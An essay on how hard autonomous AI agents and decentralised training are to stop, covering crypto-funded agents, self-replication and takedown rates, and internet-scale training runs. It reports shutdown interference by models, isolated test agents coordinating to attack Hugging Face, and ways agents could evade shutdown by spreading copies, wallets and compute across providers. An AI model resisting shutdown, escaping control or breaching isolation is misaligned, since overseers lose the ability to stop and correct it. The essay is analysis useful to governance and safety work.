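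The weakest point of Spore.fun was its income, which affects all six layers but is not part of any one of them. Secure hardware did not help the agents stay solvent. Traders could stop an agent by declining to buy its token, and X could have suspended the account that attracted those traders.

Truth Terminal was easier to stop. The artist and researcher Andy Ayrey created it as a performance, a chatbot that posted provocative and absurd messages on X. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin, and a token its fans launched reached a peak value of $1 billion. Hu and Rong identify its X account as its single point of failure. X could have ended most of what the agent did by suspending that account, though the agent's bitcoin would have remained. Ayrey could presumably also have shut the chatbot down.

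The agent Freysa had a narrower job, which Alea Research describes as guarding a pot of money on a blockchain called Base while players paid rising fees to try to talk it into handing the money over. Nobody could overrule its decisions, but onchainlu explains in *Freysa* that a committee could replace its code at scheduled times if enough members approved. Between those times, the agent alone was in control. The agent itself was therefore the weakest layer, because the committee could have used an update to stop it, though in an emergency the committee might have had to wait for the next scheduled time.

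These cases show that builders can remove particular people's power to stop an agent, including their own. They are poor evidence that capable systems can be hard to stop, because the agents only did fairly undemanding things such as writing posts, trading tokens and judging arguments. The case whose infrastructure was hardest to shut down also had the shortest-lived agents, though a speculative token market may be an unusually bad place for an agent to earn enough to keep running.

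### Renting a model and having one

The choice of model matters more than most of the other engineering. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) whose developers had given up all access to it. The agent had sole control of an email account and an X account because the developers never held the passwords. But the lock-out was designed to be temporary, since *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) mentions a timed window for recovering the credentials.

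Suppose first that an agent of this kind sends every question to a model that a company runs. If the company closes the account, the agent stops doing anything useful, however well the TEE protects its keys. It still has its money and might pay a second company, but only a few companies offer the most capable models, and all of them are easy to find and subject to some government's orders. The chokepoint view is right about this agent, because its most capable part is also the easiest to shut off, and decentralising the other layers achieves almost nothing.

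If the agent runs an open-weight model inside the TEE, no company can withdraw the model, so the weakest layer must be somewhere else. For a small model, that layer probably isn't the hardware. Hu and Rong give the example of a compressed 27-billion-parameter model running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. A large model may need dozens of specialised chips, which far fewer hosts can offer, and fewer still with a TEE that covers them. The agent also still depends on the TEE makers. If it earns its income through an X account, the company that runs X can still cut that income off.

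A builder who switches to open weights gives up only some months of progress, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. In return, the agent no longer depends on a company that could stop it in minutes. This is the best practical argument for the decentralisation view. It holds even if nobody trains a frontier model over the internet, but it requires companies to keep releasing strong open-weight models, and Long expects them to stop once they need to recover their costs.

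Hu and Rong would object that the weakest-layer rule makes such agents look too fragile. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* they use a different set of six layers (model, training, compute, the software that turns a model into an agent, identity, and ownership). They argue that partial decentralisation across several layers is enough to defeat governance, even if no layer is fully decentralised, because the parts recombine easily. For example, an agent on an ordinary cloud service can move to a home computer or a decentralised network when a government applies pressure.

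This view is partly right. The rule should count the providers that an agent could move to as well as the one it is using now, and with an open-weight model there may be many. But some of the decentralised layers have no bearing on whether a running agent can be stopped. Decentralised training doesn't help an agent once its model is finished, and an owner's anonymity makes the owner hard to punish but doesn't keep a server on. Moving also requires a copy of the agent's weights, memory and keys outside the host that is about to shut it down. If the only keys are in a TEE on that host, the secrecy that protected the agent also prevents it from moving. Somebody also has to notice the threat, find a new host, pay for it and start the copy, unless the agent is capable enough to do this itself.

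## The view that capability itself makes a system harder to stop

People who hold the third view think a capable enough agent could move to a new host before the old one shut it down, and would get better at this as it got better at everything else. The skills that make a system useful would then also keep it running, so a designer would not have to give up usefulness to make the system harder to stop.

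### What capability does to Sourbut's six properties

The six properties in Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* are rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness (having backups), dependence, defence and expansionism (copying or growing). Rapidity and imperceptibility both lead people to react too late. Imperceptibility also covers harmful goals. People may know exactly how powerful a system is and still leave it on because they have no idea what it will do. The essay singles out expansionism because it often brings the other properties with it. For example, spare copies are backups, and exponential growth is easy to miss until it is very fast.

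Capability most clearly strengthens defence, since Sourbut's examples of it include hacking and propaganda, which both take skill. It also helps with expansionism, because every copy needs a computer and getting one takes skill or money. Capability may also increase rapidity if AI systems help develop their successors, although Sourbut points out that human engineers and investors have produced fast growth without that help.

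Capability affects dependence less directly. People use more capable systems for more things, so more people lose something when a system stops, and *If Anyone Builds It* adds that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. Sourbut expects dependence to be the first of the six to matter in practice, and thinks emotional attachment may matter as much as economic reliance. But users may object to losing a chatbot even if it isn't highly capable.

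Robustness and hidden harmful ends depend least on capability. Even simple software often has backups. Sourbut notes that researchers could not reliably detect goals even in networks with only millions of parameters, tiny by today's standards. A very capable system might hide its aims better, but people would also struggle to detect a weak system's aims.

Sourbut writes that enough of any one property can make a system very hard to unplug. That seems right, but capability tends to change several properties at once, and some of the changes help people who want to stop the system. An agent that copies itself onto a thousand servers has more backups, but it is also more likely to be noticed. Switching off a service that millions of people depend on is disruptive, but the company that runs it is well known.

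### From a tool to a self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao, Zhang and Song develop this idea in the most detail in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and manages the resources it runs on, and that plans and acts online without continued human involvement. It must be able to work without real-time oversight, fund itself without a fixed sponsor, adapt when its surroundings change, and move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down. Such an agent is therefore hard to stop by definition, but it is still an open question whether making agents more capable will produce one.

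The paper describes four levels on the way there.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using accounts and compute that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor, by ending the process or withdrawing access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Its host, however much money the agent has |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its memory and keys | Outsiders who remove copies faster than it makes them |
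| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own tools, strategies and code as conditions change | No single organisation acting alone |

No agent had reached Level 4 when the paper came out in April 2026. The most dramatic incident since then involved agents still at Level 1. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test in July 2026, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. They carried on inside OpenAI's infrastructure until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged them and the company began shutting them down.

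These agents earned nothing, held no money and bought no compute. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that their weights never left OpenAI's machines, so somebody could have found the machines and cut the power. The agents' skill may have helped them go unnoticed for those six days, though slow monitoring could explain that too. Once OpenAI knew about them, it could stop them without anyone else's cooperation.

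ITWeb nevertheless argues that developers can close the gap between these agents and self-sovereign ones by buying what they need, without further research. Payment systems for machines exist, compute is for sale, and agents have already earned some money online. This argument is incomplete, because a developer who buys an agent a server and sets up a wallet for it still can't buy it customers who will pay more than the server costs.

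### Ball's case that such agents are inevitable

Ball argued in September 2026 that self-sovereign agents will arrive whatever anyone does. Businesses want agents that work unsupervised for long periods and cope with changing conditions, so developers will build many of the necessary abilities for commercial reasons. An agent with a long-term goal may then have reason to protect its money, compute and copies. Current models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown, but much less often when told to allow it. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* reports that in October 2026 tests by the safety organisation Fangcun AI, a DeepSeek model interfered in 39% of runs after only a warning and in 2.56% after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

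Better training might make one company's agents less inclined to protect themselves, but Ball doubts that anyone can impose it on every developer in the world. Someone might also release the first self-sovereign agent on purpose. Ball has met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release such agents.

That last point is the most persuasive, because one determined developer is enough. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out, and that even a few could do a lot of damage, as early malware did. Somebody will probably launch such an agent, but it may not last long. The developers of Spore.fun launched agents that nobody could shut down, and all 13 descendants of the first one had stopped running within six months.

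Ball's remedy also suggests that outsiders would keep a good deal of power. He opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents because it would push all of them towards crime. Instead, he wants every agent to carry a permanent identifier, so that businesses could refuse to deal with criminal agents and freeze their assets, while lawful ones could trade freely. Refusing to deal with an agent only works if it needs something that people control, and Ball evidently thinks it would.

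Compute is one such thing. Most software costs almost nothing to run one more time, but a large language model needs a lot of computation, and therefore electricity and money. Ball calls this the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI. It already constrains commercial developers. According to Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*, OpenAI offered its always-on agent only to people paying at least $100 a month, and Meta launched its own only in the United States because, in Mark Zuckerberg's words, it was "very compute-intensive to run".

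### What a better model earns and what it costs

*Self-Sovereign Agent* turns this limit into a condition for reaching Level 2. An agent pays its own way if

E[*R*] ≥ *C*

where E[*R*] is the revenue it can expect over some period, such as a week, and *C* is what it costs to operate over the same period. That cost includes running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees and making failed attempts.

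A more capable model may raise both sides. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Revenue per hour | Cost per hour | Surplus per hour | Surplus if costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $3 | $2 | $1 | $2 |
| Large | $7 | $9 | −$2 | $2.50 |

The large model earns more than twice as much as the small one but loses $2 an hour, so an agent running it with $480 in savings would run out of money in ten days. Switching from the small model to the large one adds $4 of revenue and $7 of cost. Capability helps an agent cover its costs only when it raises revenue by more than it raises cost. If costs halved and revenue stayed the same, the large model would become the better choice. Costs could well fall that far. Hindustan Times reports that Zuckerberg expects Meta's agent to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

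Better models can also save money by failing less often. Take a job that pays $7. If a small model spends $2 on each attempt and succeeds one time in four, each finished job costs $8 on average, for a loss of $1. If a large model spends $5 on each attempt and succeeds four times in five, each finished job costs $6.25 on average, for a profit of 75 cents. Failing less often could matter a great deal in long jobs, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Qu and colleagues consider unreliability over long tasks a central obstacle to agents supporting themselves.

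But the benefit may disappear if every agent improves. Ball expects agents to bid against one another for online gig work until it pays little more than subsistence. In such a market, the cheapest model that can do a job sets the price, and a more capable one earns extra only from jobs that the cheap one can't do. Ball suspects that many agents will turn to crime because it sometimes pays better, but crime also gives more people a reason to get rid of them.

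An agent that meets the condition on average can still go bankrupt if it has too little saved. For example, an agent that spends $200 a day and has a 10% chance each day of receiving $3,000 will receive $300 a day on average, $100 more than it spends. If it starts with $1,000, it can last only five days without a payment, and the chance of receiving none in that time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Running out of money doesn't always stop an agent permanently, though. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an imagined future standard for the Ethereum blockchain, under which an agent passes to an heir when its owner dies. As Hu and Fangting point out, an agent on a blockchain freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction, and anyone who puts money in its wallet can revive it, even decades later. A copy on a rented server is more fragile, because the host can delete it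 when the rent stops.

An agent doesn't have to be clever to stay solvent if somebody else provides the money. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a fleet of file-sharing servers that used fixed rules, with no language model, to renew leases and start new servers. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days and then shrank until the last one expired on day 153. With an income, it was still running after 510 simulated days, having started 268 servers and lost 190. But the researchers set that income at ten times the minimum the fleet needed, partly because their simulated payment network lost about half the payments.

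So a very simple program can keep itself running as long as money comes in. Capability matters mainly because a more capable agent might be able to earn the money itself, which nobody set these servers up to do.

### Copies made and copies removed

To reach Level 3, an agent must produce new copies faster than outsiders remove them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* writes these rates as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. Let *s* be the number of new copies per existing copy per day, and *r* the proportion of copies that outsiders remove each day. If both stay constant, *N* copies today become *N* × e^((*s* − *r*)*t*) after *t* days. The population doubles every ln 2 ÷ (*s* − *r*) days if *s* is larger, and halves every ln 2 ÷ (*r* − *s*) days if *r* is larger.

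A hypothetical population of 1,000 copies would grow by 10% a day without removals. It doubles in about 35 days if outsiders remove 8% a day, but halves in about the same time if they remove 12%. The higher removal rate shortens the average copy's life from about twelve days to about eight, which is enough in this example to turn growth into decline. Outsiders therefore don't need to find every copy at once to shrink the population.

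A more capable agent might set up copies faster and be harder to find, which would raise *s* and lower *r*. But *r* also depends on how hard people try to stop the copies. People are likely to try harder as the copies multiply and do more harm, and they can use capable AI systems to help. So we can't tell from improvements in agents alone whether the gap between *s* and *r* has grown or shrunk.

Such growth also could not last. At 2% a day, 1,000 copies would become more than a million in a year, and each would need to pay for its compute. Long before then, new copies would probably be competing with old ones for the same work, and many would no longer cover their costs.

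### When one action removes many copies

The condition is most misleading when copies depend on the same thing. An average removal rate implies that outsiders remove copies one by one, but a single decision can sometimes remove hundreds.

If one company hosts 900 of the 1,000 hypothetical copies and closes all of those accounts, 100 copies remain. Growing at 2% a day, they take about 115 days to return to 1,000. If outsiders can arrange a closure that removes 90% of the copies every 100 days, the population shrinks by about a quarter each time, even though new copies outnumber removals on all the days between closures. If the company had hosted all 1,000 copies, the first closure would have removed every one, whatever their growth rate.

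Including the closures in the average removal rate would make the arithmetic work again for partial losses. But someone who had watched for three months without seeing a closure would have measured a removal rate of 8% and concluded that the population was safe from extinction.

The simulated file-sharing fleet started 268 servers but still had several weaknesses of this kind. Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge that it rented every server through one marketplace and had no way to switch to another. Every server also took its updates from the same code repository, so anyone who gained control of that repository could have changed the whole fleet.

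Money can be another shared weakness. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy can keep its own wallet, all copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can keep its own and pay the developer a share of its surplus. With a shared wallet, the developer can hold back all the copies by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want to make money. If those first agents rely on a shared wallet, they could be among the easiest to stop, at least for the developer or for a court that can find the developer.

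Separate wallets don't protect an agent's money if one company can freeze all of it. Hu and Fangting suggest that when nobody can shut down an agent on a blockchain, control will move to the businesses it relies on. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, could freeze its funds. The agent's program would still exist, but the agent might have no way to pay for a model or a server.

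A capable agent could respond by spreading its copies and money among several independent companies. This is where capability could add most to its resistance, but spreading out costs money. Suppose each copy of the small model in the earlier example earns $3 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run on the cheapest host, but $3.50 on any other. Each copy then makes $1 an hour on the cheapest host and loses 50 cents an hour elsewhere. The agent therefore has a financial reason to keep all its copies on the cheapest host, where one company can remove them together. An agent that earned $6 an hour per copy at the same cost could afford to use the other hosts too.

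## Can capable models be trained without a concentrated cluster?

An agent that spreads its copies over several hosts still needs a model that somebody has trained. If training a capable model requires one huge cluster, whoever controls that cluster can prevent the next model from being trained, no matter how many hosts could run it. Several groups have therefore tried to train large models on machines that are far apart, including some owned by strangers.

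### Why training needs fast links

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software calculates how to adjust every weight so that the model would have predicted that text slightly better. To save time, developers run many copies of the model at once and give each copy a different part of the batch. The copies then have to pool their adjustments before the next step. Otherwise each copy would learn only from its own part, and the copies would become different models.

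Pooling moves a lot of data. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, has an update of 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that a step in a data centre takes less than a second, so chips joined by such a connection would spend nearly all their time waiting. At typical home upload speeds, which are even slower, training a model like DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

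Data centres get round this with dedicated cables that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. But because every copy has to finish a step before any copy can start the next, one broken chip can hold up all the others. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and Avraham and colleagues note that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A network of strangers' machines would be slower and break down more often.

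### How sites can train alone and then merge

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, has the copies pool their work much less often. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, up to about 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which gives the total change it has made.
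4. The sites average these changes.
5. They apply the average to the starting weights, and every site begins the next round from the result.

If θ is the starting set of weights, θ*ₘ* is what site *m* ends up with, and there are *M* sites, then the average change is

Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ − θ*ₘ*)

and, in the simplest version, the new starting point is θ − Δ. Suppose one weight starts at 1.0 and three sites move it to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their average is 0.2, and the merged weight is 0.8. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries some of the direction of earlier merges into the current one. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this gives much better models than plain averaging.

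In the 70-billion-parameter example, a merge still takes 19 minutes, but the sites merge only once every 500 steps, so the average is about 2 seconds per step. The model loses some quality as a result. Epoch AI reports that this loss is small even at 500 steps but grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, training would need roughly six times as much compute as on a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

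Later methods reduce the remaining delays. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, so data is sent steadily instead of in bursts. Decoupled DiLoCo, from Google, does not wait for slow or broken sites. Once enough sites have sent updates, a central program merges the ones it has received, and a site that has been offline picks up the latest weights when it returns.

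SparseLoCo reduces the data in each merge by sending only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and saving the rest to add to the next round. Each change it sends takes 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position, instead of the 32 bits it would take uncompressed. Together, these steps shrink the data by a factor of 64 × 32 ÷ 14, or about 146, on top of the savings from merging less often.

All these methods require each site to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. Pluralis Research instead gives each machine a few of the model's layers, and the machines process text in a chain. Long pointed out in 2024 that one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model is only about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card. The machines have to send intermediate results over the internet for every batch, so Avraham and colleagues compress them about a hundredfold.

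### One owner with many sites

A large company can spread a training run across many sites without giving up control of it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build, and would be fast enough for the sites to pool their updates at every step. Epoch AI calls this decentralised training, but in Kryś and colleagues' terms it is distributed, and the company could stop the run at any time.

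Distributing a training run across sites makes it harder to stop by shutting down any one of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports Google simulations of 1.2 million failure-prone chips, in which an ordinary run did useful work 58% of the time and a run split into eight independent groups did so 88% of the time. It also reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained in such groups were about as good as conventionally trained ones. A power cut or a local court order that closed one group's site would leave the other seven training. The owner could still stop all eight, and the central program that merges their work is a chokepoint, because the groups' models would diverge without it.

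Governments could probably still find the owner of compute spread across many sites. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, say that only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites. Joining many small sites would also take large amounts of new fibre, and construction on that scale is easy to see.

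A training run may be harder to stop if the developer rents machines from several cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run into smaller jobs across providers so that none of them sees its full size. Low-communication methods make this easier because the jobs rarely need to exchange data, and the developer can delay the exchanges to disguise their pattern. Each provider could stop its own part within minutes but might see no reason to.

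### The largest decentralised runs

Decentralised training began with small volunteer projects. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken over three months on a standard eight-chip server. It also mentions a public run in 2025 that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. The table lists four larger or more recent runs. The text tokens in it are fragments of words, unrelated to the tokens that blockchains issue.

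| Model | Organiser | Date | Parameters | Text tokens | Operations | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes at once |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Published March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 5 × 10²³ | At least 70 in total, at most 20 per round |
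| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 330 nodes in total, about 60 at once |

The operation counts in the Consilience and Covenant-72B rows come from a common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. Covenant AI trained it through Templar, its network on the Bittensor blockchain, and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compared the model with other decentralised models and with models trained on ordinary clusters. Their tests included MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage; and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

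| Model | Where trained | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (40B) | Internet | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cluster | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| K2 (65B) | Cluster | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |

The earlier decentralised models were poor for their size. Consilience did no better than random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and INTELLECT-1 scored lower than a smaller Meta model on all three tests. Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. This is good evidence that strangers can pool their machines to train a model of this size to a respectable standard. But LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and was not the best model even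 then.

We also can't use the comparison to measure how much decentralisation reduces quality because, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models had different data and training recipes. Covenant-72B finished its training on a selected mixture of instructions, code and mathematics, which may have raised its scores for reasons unrelated to the network.

Pluralis-8B gives a cleaner comparison, although the model is much smaller. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on an ordinary cluster with the same data, and the reference model's prediction error was only slightly lower. But they trained it for less than half as many steps. They also gave it the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not from compression. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as an efficient cluster.

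According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect's later and larger project, INTELLECT-3, ran in a centralised setting, unlike the company's earlier decentralised training runs. It refined an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

### Who could have stopped these runs

None of the four runs depended on thousands of independent home computers. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. On average, about 24 participants were active at any time, and the network used the work of about 17. To halt the run by persuading participants to leave, an outsider would have had to reach a few dozen people before others replaced them.

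There were also quicker ways to stop the run. In each round, a validator chose whose work to include. It applied each participant's changes to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved. It also checked whether they improved more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which helped catch people who copied someone else's work. The network then scaled down unusually large contributions so that no participant could dominate the result. These checks would hinder the sabotage that Long suggested as an emergency way to stop training, but they also made the run depend on the validator, which raises the separate question of who controls Bittensor's validators.

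Besides the blockchain, the run depended on one company, Cloudflare, whose storage participants used to exchange their work. If Cloudflare had closed their accounts, the participants would have had to agree on another provider and move to it before they could merge their work again. That might have taken only days, so closing the accounts would probably have interrupted the run rather than ended it.

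Pluralis kept more control. Its software admitted each machine, assigned it to a part of the model, and issued it a short-lived credential that Pluralis could decline to renew. Only Pluralis's own machines could average the weights, and only they held the first and last of the model's seven stages. Those two stages accounted for about 30% of the computing power. Since every piece of text had to pass through all seven stages, Pluralis could have stopped the run by switching off its own machines. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized", although they want later versions to work without central coordination.

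They also say that no single party ever has the full weights with this method, which is central to Long's plan for a model that its contributors own. In this run, however, Pluralis had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies to cloud storage, so it could have assembled the whole model.

The run coped well with losing other people's machines. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. When a large group left together, training got worse for a while, then recovered without anyone stepping in. Pluralis could have stopped the run at once, but an outsider with no influence over Pluralis would have found that hard. Stopping the Covenant-72B run would have achieved less, because Covenant AI has published the finished weights and copies from earlier in the run, and no one can recall them.

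### How far decentralised training is from the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, and the time to close it would be

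ln(gap) ÷ ln(ratio of yearly growth factors) = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI itself estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. Either way, decentralised training would catch up around 2031.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If decentralised runs grew tenfold a year instead of 20-fold, they would take ten years to catch up, and at sevenfold they would take more than 20. At fivefold they would never catch up. Equal compute would also not mean equal quality, because merging wastes some of it. A sixfold penalty, like the one extrapolated for 10,000 sites, would add more than a year even at 20-fold growth.

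The growth of decentralised training runs already shows some signs of slowing. The largest that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ operations. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of nearly 3 × 10²⁴ by the middle of 2026, but Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ and Pluralis-8B far less. Two runs are too few to establish that growth has slowed, especially as Pluralis was testing a method and chose to admit only 60 contributors at a time. Still, a network with a handful of machines can grow 20-fold much more easily than one that already has thousands.

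Slow connections may not be what limits these networks. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer that training a frontier model over a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. But Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that adding stronger compression to the methods behind INTELLECT-1 could in theory allow a model eight times larger, and so a run with about 64 times as much compute. Covenant-72B later confirmed much of this. Its participants trained a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 and spent only about 70 seconds exchanging data for every 20 minutes of training. Nobody has tried these methods on a frontier model, but Erdil's "almost impossible" now looks too strong.

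The harder problem is getting enough chips. Most are outside the largest data centre, which Epoch AI estimates holds less than 2% of the world's AI compute, but their owners have other uses for them. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to the training of GPT-4 and twice the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but well short of today's frontier. The money invested in Bitcoin mining equipment, about $30 billion, would buy a gigawatt-scale site capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier training run in 2025. Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralised networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their present size, enough for three to six more years of rapid growth. Only growth in the upper part of that range would last long enough for decentralised training to catch up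 with the frontier.

Whether decentralised networks grow that much depends on who pays. Volunteers are keen on a small scale. Of the 612 computers or local networks that asked to join the Pluralis-8B training run, 404 never got in, mostly because it was full. But Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent that much on capital projects roughly every three hours that year. So on present evidence the chokepoint view is right about training at the frontier, mainly for economic reasons. Decentralised networks could change that by paying contributors far more than they do now, but nobody has yet shown where the money would come from.

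### Using a model that somebody else has trained

A group without a cluster can instead download an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones, whereas Covenant-72B, which was trained in a decentralised way, roughly matched a model almost three years old. Downloading is therefore currently much better than decentralised training.

This route needs a concentrated cluster only until the developer releases the weights. A government that persuaded a few large developers to stop publishing weights could therefore slow the supply of new open models without affecting the ones people already have. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter most in that situation, because it would be another source of open models.

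People can also improve a downloaded model together. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training software adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Generating attempts takes most of the compute, and separate machines can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter less. Prime Intellect used over 800 nodes in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

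A group with modest resources can also eventually train models that once needed a frontier cluster, because better data and methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Covenant-72B, for example, needed a little over half as many operations as LLaMA-2-70B to get similar scores. One pair of models can't establish a yearly rate, so suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls to a third each year. Suppose also that the largest decentralised pool starts 1,000 times smaller than a frontier run and only doubles each year, while frontier runs keep growing fivefold.

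| Years from now | Compute needed for today's frontier level | Decentralised pool | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 333 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 111 | 4 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 37 | 8 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 625,000 |

After four years the pool can train a model as capable as today's best, even though frontier runs have grown from 1,000 times the pool's size to about 39,000 times. A developer who insists on the most capable model of the day has to use a concentrated cluster and faces a worse trade-off than before, but one satisfied with today's level no longer faces that trade-off in training. Open-weight releases could bring this change sooner, since a group that downloads a model needs no training pool.

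Which of these developers matters more depends on the danger. If a model becomes dangerous once it can help someone design a pathogen, controlling the largest clusters only delays the day when people can train such a model without one. If an attacker has to outdo defenders who use frontier models, for example to break into well-protected computers, a model that only matches the frontier models of four years earlier may not be much of a threat, and controlling the largest clusters remains useful for longer.

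## Do decentralised networks stay decentralised as they grow?

A pool of small owners can already run an open-weight model, and may eventually train good ones. How hard it is to stop such a pool depends on how many members an outsider would have to reach, and that number can shrink even as the membership grows. On the chokepoint view, it will shrink, because growth concentrates a network's stake and funding in a few hands. If that happens, the decentralisation view is wrong, however many people join.

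### How many parties it takes

The usual measure is the Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. It is the smallest number of parties whose combined share is enough to halt or control a network. Rank the parties from largest to smallest, call their shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and let *q* be the share that someone has to exceed. The coefficient is the smallest *k* for which

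*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ > *q*

Suppose the five largest parties hold 22, 14, 10, 8 and 6%. The coefficient is two if a third is enough to block the network, because 22 + 14 = 36. It is four if control takes more than half, because the top three hold 46% and the top four hold 54%. It is at least seven if the threshold is two-thirds, because the top five hold 60% and the sixth can add at most 6%.

One network therefore has several coefficients, one for each thing someone might want to do to it. On many networks, a block of transactions becomes final only when more than two-thirds of the voting power approves it, so operators with a third can halt the network by refusing to vote. Censoring one user is harder, because an operator can leave that user's transactions out of its own blocks but the next operator may include them. Lasting censorship takes a majority that also rejects other operators'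 blocks. Reversing transactions that are already final usually means changing the rules, which requires most operators to install new software.

A government that wants to stop a single AI agent on a large network could halt the whole network, which requires the fewest parties to act but harms every other user. Cutting off only the agent would spare those users but require more parties to act.

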